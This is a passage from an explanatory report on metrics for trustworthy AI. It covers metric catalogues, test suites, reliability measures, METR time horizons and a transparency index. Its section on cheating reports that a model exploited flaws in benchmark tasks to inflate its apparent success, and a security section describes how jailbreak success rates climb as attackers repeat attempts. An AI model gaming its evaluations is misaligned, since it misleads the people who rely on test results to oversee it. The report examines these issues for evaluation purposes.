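| Secure & Resilient | 48 | 41 | 26 |
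| Accurate & Bias-Managed | 35 | 28 | 0 |
| Explainable & Interpretable | 31 | 24 | 14 |
| Fair | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Privacy-Enhanced | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| Safe | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Accountable & Transparent | 19 | 12 | 8 |

The seven general methods have all eight tags: field pilots, focus groups and interviews, impact assessments, feedback after release, experiments with human subjects, usability research and user surveys. A tester could use them to study almost anything about a system, so readers can learn little from them about how well the catalogue covers any one characteristic.

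Without them, "Accountable & Transparent" has 12 entries. Eight are statistics for annotator agreement, which measure how closely the people or models grading outputs agree with each other. High agreement suggests that the graders and their guidelines are reliable, but it is unrelated to who is accountable for the system's mistakes. The other four are TruthfulQA, the ETHICS benchmark, a rating scale for users' trust, and a check on whether an explanation highlights relevant features of the input.

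None of the 12 entries measures whether a system keeps logs, whether an auditor can trace a decision, or whether someone harmed by a decision can get it corrected. If the benefits agency wanted to track how often staff correct the chatbot's wrong advice, the closest entry would be the general method for feedback after release, which includes analysing complaints. The agency would still have to decide what to count.

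"Valid & Reliable" looks much better covered, with 33 metrics, but all of them also belong to some other characteristic, such as fairness or explainability. They don't include the share of questions that a system answers correctly every time, the measure that favoured chatbot A over chatbot B. The catalogue also has no separate entries for sensitivity, false-positive rate or the Brier score, perhaps because contributors thought them too familiar to list. A hospital buying a scan reader still needs those three measures far more than it needs the "L∞ norm", the largest change that an attacker makes to any single input feature.

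Many of the security metrics come from research on inputs, often images, altered to fool a classifier. Only one entry in the catalogue deals mainly with whether a system misuses the tools connected to it, a central risk with agents. The mix of metrics probably reflects what researchers have published more than what buyers need.

### What a tag establishes

A tag shows that someone considered an entry relevant to a characteristic. This helps a tester find candidates, but it is not evidence of construct validity.

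One of the four tags on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on common misconceptions, is "Accountable & Transparent", which is doubtful. The tag has some basis, since a model that repeats falsehoods misleads its users, but the benchmark does not test whether a developer discloses how the model works or whether anyone corrects its errors. Scores on TruthfulQA also largely follow general ability, as Ren and colleagues found, and so do scores on ETHICS, whose only tag is "Accountable & Transparent". A vendor who offered either score as evidence of accountability would mostly be showing that its model was capable. The catalogue omits this problem because each entry cites only the paper that introduced the benchmark.

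The tags are also inconsistent. "Truthfulness Score" and "Falsification Rate" are about whether a model tells the truth, yet their only tag is "Safe". Seven of the eight agreement statistics have the "Valid & Reliable" tag, but the eighth, simple percentage agreement, does not. Testers should therefore search the catalogue by subject as well as by tag to avoid missing relevant entries.

A tag also doesn't show which scores are good. "Compliance Rate", which is tagged "Safe", is the percentage of prompts that a model complies with. A high rate is good if the prompts are harmless but alarming if they ask for help with a poisoning. The definition does not specify the prompts, so two vendors could report the same metric and mean opposite things by it.

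The characteristics may also change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists an instruction to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If the new version narrows what "fair" covers, some entries may need different tags even though their formulas stay the same.

### The OECD's catalogue

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is broader than NIST's. It includes software, guidelines and staff training as well as metrics, and it sorts them by the OECD's AI principles.

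Much of the sorting is automatic. A program collects AI projects from GitHub and keeps those starred or copied by the most users. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the relevant principle, and the OECD says a review follows. For metrics, the OECD searches a database of research papers and again uses ChatGPT to assign some fields, including the principle. People can also submit metrics, and the OECD requires at least one link or reference with each.

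Popularity is weak evidence that a tool measures what its makers claim. The cut-off is also unclear, because the catalogue's description gives it as the top 1% of projects in one place and the top 10% in another.

It is also unclear how much the OECD checks the entries. It says that its Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but the same page carries a notice that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed". Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Karine Perset, head of the OECD's working party on AI governance, said the organisation cannot vet every tool. The staff probably check that a submission is genuine and fairly described, and leave users to find out whether the method works.

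Some of the listed metrics relate to a principle only through how a tester uses them. In November 2025 the OECD listed the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank could use it to compare the credit scores that a model gives to men and women, but an engineer could also use it to compare this year's input data with last year's, which has nothing to do with fairness.

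The same list included SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. Both produce explanations, but a tester needs another method to check their accuracy. NIST's catalogue is more useful here because several of its metrics test explanations, for instance by altering an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

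Kaye and Dixon (2023) had already warned in *Risky Analysis* that tools of this kind can create false confidence if nobody evaluates them. Both work for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, and Dixon had helped create the OECD catalogue. They examined 18 tools for governing AI, from places including Canada, Ghana and Singapore, and Andrews reports that more than a third had critical flaws. Six of the 18 mentioned SHAP or LIME, which usually explain one output at a time and so can mislead a tester who wants to understand a complex model as a whole.

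Their other main example was the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US test for signs of discrimination in hiring. It raises a concern when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. US employment officials have warned against using it as the only measure of fairness, but the researchers found it in software meant for other purposes and other countries. They found 15 entries in the OECD catalogue that used or referred to the rule, SHAP or LIME. Some may have used them appropriately, so 15 is an upper limit on the number of faulty entries.

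NIST's catalogue has a similar problem. Its entry for "Demographic Parity" gives 0.8 as a common threshold and cites the four-fifths rule, but does not say that the rule was written for hiring. A benefits agency has no obvious reason to accept that one group of claimants gets correct advice only 80% as often as another.

The OECD says that metrics can help show whether a system is fair, accurate, explainable, transparent, robust, safe or secure. That list omits accountability and benefit to society, which are both among the OECD's five principles. One entry in the catalogue is meant to measure "Explainability/accountability", but it treats the two as a single property, even though a clear explanation of a wrong decision does not give anyone the power to reverse it.

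### Suites that run the tests

AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, comes with most of the tests already chosen, whereas testers using a catalogue have to choose the tests and run them themselves. The version the authority open-sourced in 2023 covered 11 principles but had technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. Those tests worked on conventional models such as classifiers, but not on language models.

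For the other principles, including accountability and human oversight, a company answered questions about its procedures and cited documents as evidence. Companies tested their own systems, and the resulting report did not include a pass or fail result. An answer under "accountability" could therefore show that a complaints procedure existed, but not whether complaints led to anything.

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a test suite for language models based on the EU AI Act. They grouped the Act's requirements under six principles, translated the requirements into technical ones, and chose existing benchmarks to test these. When they ran the suite on 12 prominent models, they found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found shortcomings in the benchmarks for those subjects,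 so a low score could be partly due to a flawed benchmark.

The match between law and benchmark is the researchers' own interpretation, and a high score does not make a model legally compliant. A score is good evidence of compliance only if the technical requirement captures what the law demands and the benchmark measures that requirement. Both conditions are hard to meet for human oversight. A benchmark can measure how a model responds to prompts, but not whether the person supervising it has the time and authority to overrule it.

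COMPL-AI is better for buyers who want to compare language models, because it runs the same tests on every model. Answers to AI Verify's questions are harder to compare, but its accountability questions at least concern the organisation responsible for the system.

### Which principles had metrics in 2024

McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, searched the research literature for metrics. They screened 971 papers from a Google Scholar search, followed up citations, and ended with 63 publications. They sorted the metrics they found under the seven principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019.

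| Principle | Metrics found | Example of a metric or proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Many | Differences in outcomes between groups |
| Technical robustness and safety | Several | Success rate of simulated attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | A handful | The privacy setting ε (epsilon), where lower is more private |
| Transparency | A handful | Share of a dataset that is accurate |
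| Human agency and oversight | None | Whether a person can stop the system |
| Accountability | None | Whether an outsider can audit the system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Effects on jobs and use of energy |

The three "none" results are less conclusive than they look. McCormack and Bendechache used "metric" mainly for quantities that a tester calculates from interactions with an AI system. For example, the average time an agency takes to correct a wrong decision would not count, because it comes from the agency's records. Their search terms included "fairness", "transparency" and "governance", but not "accountability" or "oversight", so they may have missed relevant work. However, they found several metrics for robustness without searching for that term.

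NIST's catalogue has the same gap in accountability, although it is two years newer and has different contributors, so probably few people have found a way to measure accountability by testing a system's outputs. Measures drawn from an organisation's records may well exist where neither group looked. The catalogue cannot be used to confirm the other two gaps because it has no tag for human oversight or for effects on society and the environment.

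Even a long list of metrics may not contain the right one. The review describes how Lee and Floridi, who studied mortgage-lending algorithms, found none of the existing fairness metrics suitable and combined parts of them into a new one. In many of the other papers, researchers picked a metric to show that their own technique worked and did not explain the choice.

McCormack and Bendechache concluded that regulators in each sector should help develop metrics, thresholds and acceptable trade-offs for particular uses, because a medical device and a credit-scoring system need different ones. They also sketched how a mortgage lender might assess its system under each principle. For fairness, privacy and robustness, they pointed to existing metrics. For accountability, they advised the lender to evaluate whether the system can be audited and whether its risk management follows the relevant standards,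 but suggested no numerical measure for either.

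## Measuring reliability

Testers have many more metrics for reliability than for accountability. They most often report accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, but this covers only part of reliability. Because accuracy is an average, it cannot show whether the system would handle the same case correctly tomorrow (consistency), whether its stated confidence helps users spot its errors (calibration), whether it still works with new wording or equipment (robustness), or how much damage its errors do (severity of failure). Each of these requires a separate measure.

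Older branches of engineering have measured different aspects of reliability separately for decades. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), all at Princeton University, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control. They found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety, which they define narrowly as how often failures cause harm and how severe the harm is. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a limit that an average success rate cannot express. The researchers turned the four concerns into twelve metrics for AI agents and applied them to 15 language models.

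### Average performance

Accuracy is a poor guide even to average performance when one outcome is rare. The hospital's scan reader got 947 of its 1,000 test scans right, an accuracy of 94.7%. A program that never marked anything would get 90%, because 900 of the scans were healthy. In the screening programme, where only one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, the program that never marked anything would get 99% and the scan reader about 95%.

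Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither gives credit for healthy scans that the system left alone:

precision = correct marks / all marks = 92 / 137 ≈ 67%

recall = correct marks / all tumours = 92 / 100 = 92%

Recall is another name for sensitivity, and the idle program's recall is zero. Precision falls as tumours become rarer, to about 16% in the screening programme, so a vendor who quotes precision should also state the share of tumours in the test set. Many researchers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 78%. The formula weights the two equally, and a hospital that fears missed tumours more than false alarms has no reason to accept that weighting.

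An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a team gave its agents equal numbers of both tasks, the average would be 52%, which is far from the rate for either one. Someone who relied on that average would check the monitoring too closely and the code not closely enough.

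A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks a team hands over, with serving code making up the rest, average success would rise from 36% to 57% without the agents improving at either. OpenAI's estimates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose by a similar amount, from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, they rose from 13% to 35%. Much of that is probably real improvement, but the company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate a change in capability.

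### Consistency

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of runs have the same accuracy, but one can be much more predictable than the other. An erratic agent might have a 10% chance of failing on any run, whatever the task, while a predictable agent always fails the same tenth of tasks and always completes the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
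| Chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success in eight tries | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency (defined below) | 0.64 | 1 |

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. A customer-service agent that handles the same request every day needs a high pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and throw away the failures. That programmer should prefer an erratic agent to a consistent one with the same average success rate, because the erratic agent is more likely to solve any given task at least once. Vendors who quote pass@k for a product that gets only one attempt overstate its reliability.

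Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, gives an example on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues reduce this to a single number. They run each task several times, work out its success rate p, and average the following over all tasks:

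outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. Of the benefits agency's two chatbots, A would score 1 and B about 0.74. A chatbot that got every question wrong would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the average success rate. Running each task only a few times also inflates the score. With five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of its true 0.64, because five runs often happen to have the same outcome.

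Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes, which matters to anyone who has to audit them. Suppose an airline's agent checks a customer's identity, looks up the booking and issues a refund. On the next run it looks up the booking, issues the refund and only then checks the identity. Both runs contain the same three actions, so a metric that compares how often each type of action occurs gives a perfect score. A metric based on order counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it takes two edits for three actions, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The study also measures how much cost and time vary between runs.

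All 15 models had low outcome consistency, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remains because busy servers group and order their arithmetic differently from moment to moment. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar actions but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem.

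### Calibration

An agent that fails one time in ten is much easier to work with if it flags the doubtful cases. Suppose the benefits chatbot attaches a confidence to each of 100 answers. It states 95% for 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It states 60% for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the size of the group:

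ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

= 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.11

Perfect calibration gives an error of zero, but the result depends on how the answers are grouped. If a tester put all 100 answers in one group, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 74%, for an error of only 0.07. The chatbot's overconfidence in some answers would partly cancel its underconfidence in others. Two vendors' figures are comparable only if both used the same groups, which a standard could easily specify.

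A chatbot that is right 74% of the time and states 74% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but a claimant cannot use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. If four answers have confidences of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and only the 70% one is wrong, the right answer has the higher confidence in two of the three possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so discrimination is 67%. Assigning confidence at random would give about 50%.

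The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

= (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.175

A lower Brier score is better, and stating 50% every time would give 0.25. Most of the 0.175 comes from the single wrong answer. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score also closely follows accuracy, so a buyer should see it alongside the ECE, not instead of it.

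Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' confidence by asking each agent to rate itself after finishing a task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on a benchmark of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agency that wants its chatbot to pass doubtful questions to staff depends mostly on discrimination, so a vendor's claim of better calibration would not be enough.

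Errors in a benchmark can distort these metrics. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24. When the Princeton team removed those 24, the agents' measured calibration improved markedly.

### Ordinary changes in conditions

Robustness tests compare performance before and after a change. NIST's catalogue lists the change in accuracy when a tester moves from clean inputs to ones that an attacker has altered, and the same subtraction works for ordinary changes. Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead, capped at 1:

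accuracy drop = accuracy before − accuracy after

robustness ratio = accuracy after / accuracy before

The drop in accuracy and the ratio of the two accuracies can lead to different conclusions. If one agent falls from 90% to 72% and another from 60% to 48%, the drops are 18 and 12 points, but both ratios are 0.80. By the drop alone, the weaker agent looks more robust, although the stronger one is still far more accurate afterward. Publishing both accuracies is safer because readers can then calculate what they need. Even then, equal averages can hide changes in individual answers. If a chatbot gets ten questions wrong that it previously answered correctly, but corrects ten earlier mistakes, its drop is zero.

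The Princeton team tested three kinds of change. They made the agents' tools fail with 20% probability, for example by timing out. They altered the format of data and the names of tool settings. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, much as one customer might ask to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. Most models scored close to the maximum on tool failures and format changes but differed widely on rewording, which is odd because rewording doesn't change what the agent is asked to do. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect changes that were too mild, since the researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the shifts agents meet in practice.

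Testers of image classifiers usually vary both the type and the strength of the changes they make to images. Suppose two classifiers that read medical scans both score 95% on clean scans and 90% on slightly blurred ones. With heavy blur, one might fall to 85% and the other to 55%. Testing with only slight blur would miss this difference, so the tester needs to measure accuracy at several levels of blur, including some heavier than the hospital expects to see.

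Blur and noise alter individual scans, but a new scanner or a different group of patients alters all of them. Scans set aside at random from the training data are a weak test of this, because they share the quirks of the training scans. A harder test uses only scans from a manufacturer or clinic that was excluded from training. Evaluators should also report results separately for each manufacturer, because the hospital may buy different machines next year and an overall average would then no longer apply.

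### Attacks and guarantees

An attacker looks for the worst input, so tests on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of security. The usual metric is attack success rate. NIST defines it for classifiers as the percentage of generated adversarial inputs (inputs designed to cause an error) that the system misclassifies. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the share of attempts that get it to do something it should refuse.

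The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on whether testers calculate it per attempt or per request. Suppose they make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. If those 50 successes are spread over 40 different requests, the success rate per request is 40%. The per-request rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

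It also rises with effort. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

attack success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt, about 10% with ten, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Some requests may never get through, which would make the curve level off, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. A vendor can also get a low figure by hiring testers who give up early. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without the number of attempts, the time and computing power spent, what the attackers knew about the system, and whether they could adapt to its defences.

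Even a determined attack can't prove that a system has no weaknesses. Certified robustness relies on a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit, such as two steps of brightness in any pixel, would alter the system's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system gets right and that have such a proof. If a scan reader has 82% accuracy under the best known attack and 70% certified accuracy, its accuracy under the worst possible attack within that limit is between 70% and 82%.

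Few types of proof scale to large models. Exact methods use a solver to check every input change allowed by the limit. The work can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network, so these methods suit small networks, such as a simple controller. Faster methods calculate a range of possible values at each layer and use it to calculate the next. The ranges widen with depth until they are too wide to prove anything, unless engineers train the network to keep them narrow, which usually makes it less accurate.

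Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the model as a sealed box. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that would get that answer, the answer cannot change within this distance of the original:

guaranteed radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

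Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The method works for a classifier of any size, though it can take thousands of runs per input. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the model on its own, and it is statistical because the system estimates p from a sample.

A radius of 1.16 is small: spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with brightness from 0 to 1, it allows each value to change by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in a normal image file. Fog, a tilted camera or a new scanner changes an image far more. A more basic problem with guarantees for language models is that someone has to define the permitted changes before proving anything about them. That is possible for a fixed list of synonyms or a few inserted characters, but not for every sentence with the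 same meaning or every web page an agent might read. Buyers of large language models and agents therefore have to rely on attack tests and ordinary robustness tests.

### Severity of failure

An airline agent that formats a date wrongly and one that refunds the wrong customer have both failed once. Rabanser and colleagues measure severity by first listing the constraints an agent must respect, such as verifying identity before changing a booking. A language model then reads the record of each task and grades any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

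safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

If an agent breaks a rule in 16 of 100 tasks, always at low severity, it scores 1 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.96. An agent that breaks a rule in 4 of 100 tasks, always at high severity, gets the same score. The airline should judge for itself whether four leaks of customer data are as bad as 16 trivial slips, and it can do so only if it sees the number of violations at each severity level.

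Average severity is misleading on its own. An agent with eight low-severity violations, one medium and one high would have an average of 0.35. If its developer eliminated the eight low ones, the average would rise to 0.75, so the agent would look worse even though it had improved. The combined safety score would correctly rise from 0.965 to 0.985.

In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and high-severity violations were rare. But running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs. If an agent made a disastrous error once in a thousand runs, 130 runs would have an 88% chance of missing it. Tests of this size can rank agents by their common mistakes, but they are too small to show that disasters are rare enough.

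### Reliability against capability

The Princeton team also calculated an overall reliability score, the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They measured predictability as 1 minus the Brier score. They left safety out so that good results elsewhere could not offset a rare disaster. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Each attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps.

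Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved most, while consistency and discrimination improved little.

The formulas can raise or lower the measured gain in reliability. The Brier score tends to improve with accuracy, so more capable models should have scored somewhat higher on overall reliability without any special effort, which makes the small rise more striking. Outcome consistency, however, can fall as a model improves. If an old model always fails a task and a new one completes it half the time, the user is better off, but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the apparent lack of progress may be due to models that have partly mastered harder tasks. Scores for tool failures and format changes also had little room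 to rise because they were already near their maximum.

The finding is solid for the two benchmarks and the one agent design used with each. It is less certain for other work, and newer models have come out since. The study's twelve formulas are a good starting point for a standard because anyone can recompute them. Outside readers of an early draft have already found a mistake in the consistency calculation, which the team corrected.

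A system needs no separate measure of reliability if its average success rate is nearly perfect. An agent with average success of 99.9% will complete eight runs in a row at least 99.2% of the time, however its failures are distributed. At 90% average success, the eight-run figure could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and OpenAI's agents were well below 90% on much of their work.

How much reliability a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use.

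### Time horizons

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons refer to the person's working time, not the model's running time.

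To calculate them, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)ᵇ

The exponent b describes how steeply performance falls. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 4 mean 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

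| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap too much to show which model is ahead, but the 80% horizon is more relevant to a buyer who wants work done without review. Even 80% reliability is too low for many purposes. For Claude Mythos Preview, b is about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon (odds of 99) at roughly three and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

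The newest models have surpassed the results in that table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, the measure METR is best known for.

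The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

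Cheating is a more serious threat to the metric. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In METR's early 2026 tests, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should state how the testers detected and scored cheating.

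METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. The November update added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were about 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. The exact multiple is doubtful because it depends on converting one index into another, but tests on real work also find models less capable than benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,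 gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities.

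## Measuring transparency

A buyer who cannot rely on a success rate alone will want to know how the developer built the system and why it gives the answers it does. People use "transparency" to mean what the developer discloses, whether explanations match what the model computed, or how well people use those explanations. Testers need separate metrics for these three properties. For example, the hospital's scan reader might come with a description of its training data and lay a heat map over each scan to show which areas affected its answer. The description can be complete while the heat map is wrong, and an accurate heat map can still leave radiologists no better at recognizing when to overrule the system.

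### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. For example, companies can earn points by disclosing the energy they used to build the model, naming their five largest sources of licensed data, or measuring and disclosing the overlap between their training data and their test questions. No company adequately disclosed that overlap.

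The team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship model and scored 13 of the companies. Seven of those 13 wrote their own reports. For the other six, the team gathered public information, used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed, and checked each of the agent's findings by hand. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good disclosure. The team also gave companies the chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

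| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the latter two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. The scores are for models that newer ones have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3.

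The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new method that let companies publish new information in their reports to the index. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

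Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much work a company put into the index.

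### Disclosure without verification

Most of the index's indicators measure only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company that published the wrong energy figure could earn the same point as one that published the right figure. A disclosure can also be true but nearly useless. AI21 Labs' emissions figure for 2024, for example, was between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a range too wide to compare with other companies' figures. Every indicator is also worth one point, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing an evaluation of the model's risks.

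The index still has some value, although the objection limits what a score can show. Once a company has published a claim, customers and journalists can try to check it, and a regulator can hold the company to it. Some indicators also reduce the need to take the company's word. Anyone can confirm that a company has released its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and one indicator covers whether the company provides the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk evaluations.

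The index is therefore best read as a measure of how much information is available to outsiders. A regulator with the power to demand records could also check a company's disclosures by picking ten at random, asking for the evidence behind each, and publishing, alongside the company's score, the share that the evidence supported.

### NIST's documentation templates

The index compares companies, but a hospital, for example, needs information about a particular product. NIST is drafting templates for that purpose. Its plan, the *Extended Outline* (2025), distinguishes between documents about datasets and documents about models. A dataset document covers topics such as intended use, sources, evaluation and limitations. A model document describes the model and how its training and evaluation data affect it, and can contain a dataset document. NIST wants suppliers to fill in the same fields so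 that readers can compare their answers.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public draft based on the outline, dated July 2026. It lists fields a document should include and others it could include. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a later version to a standards body, which may change it further.

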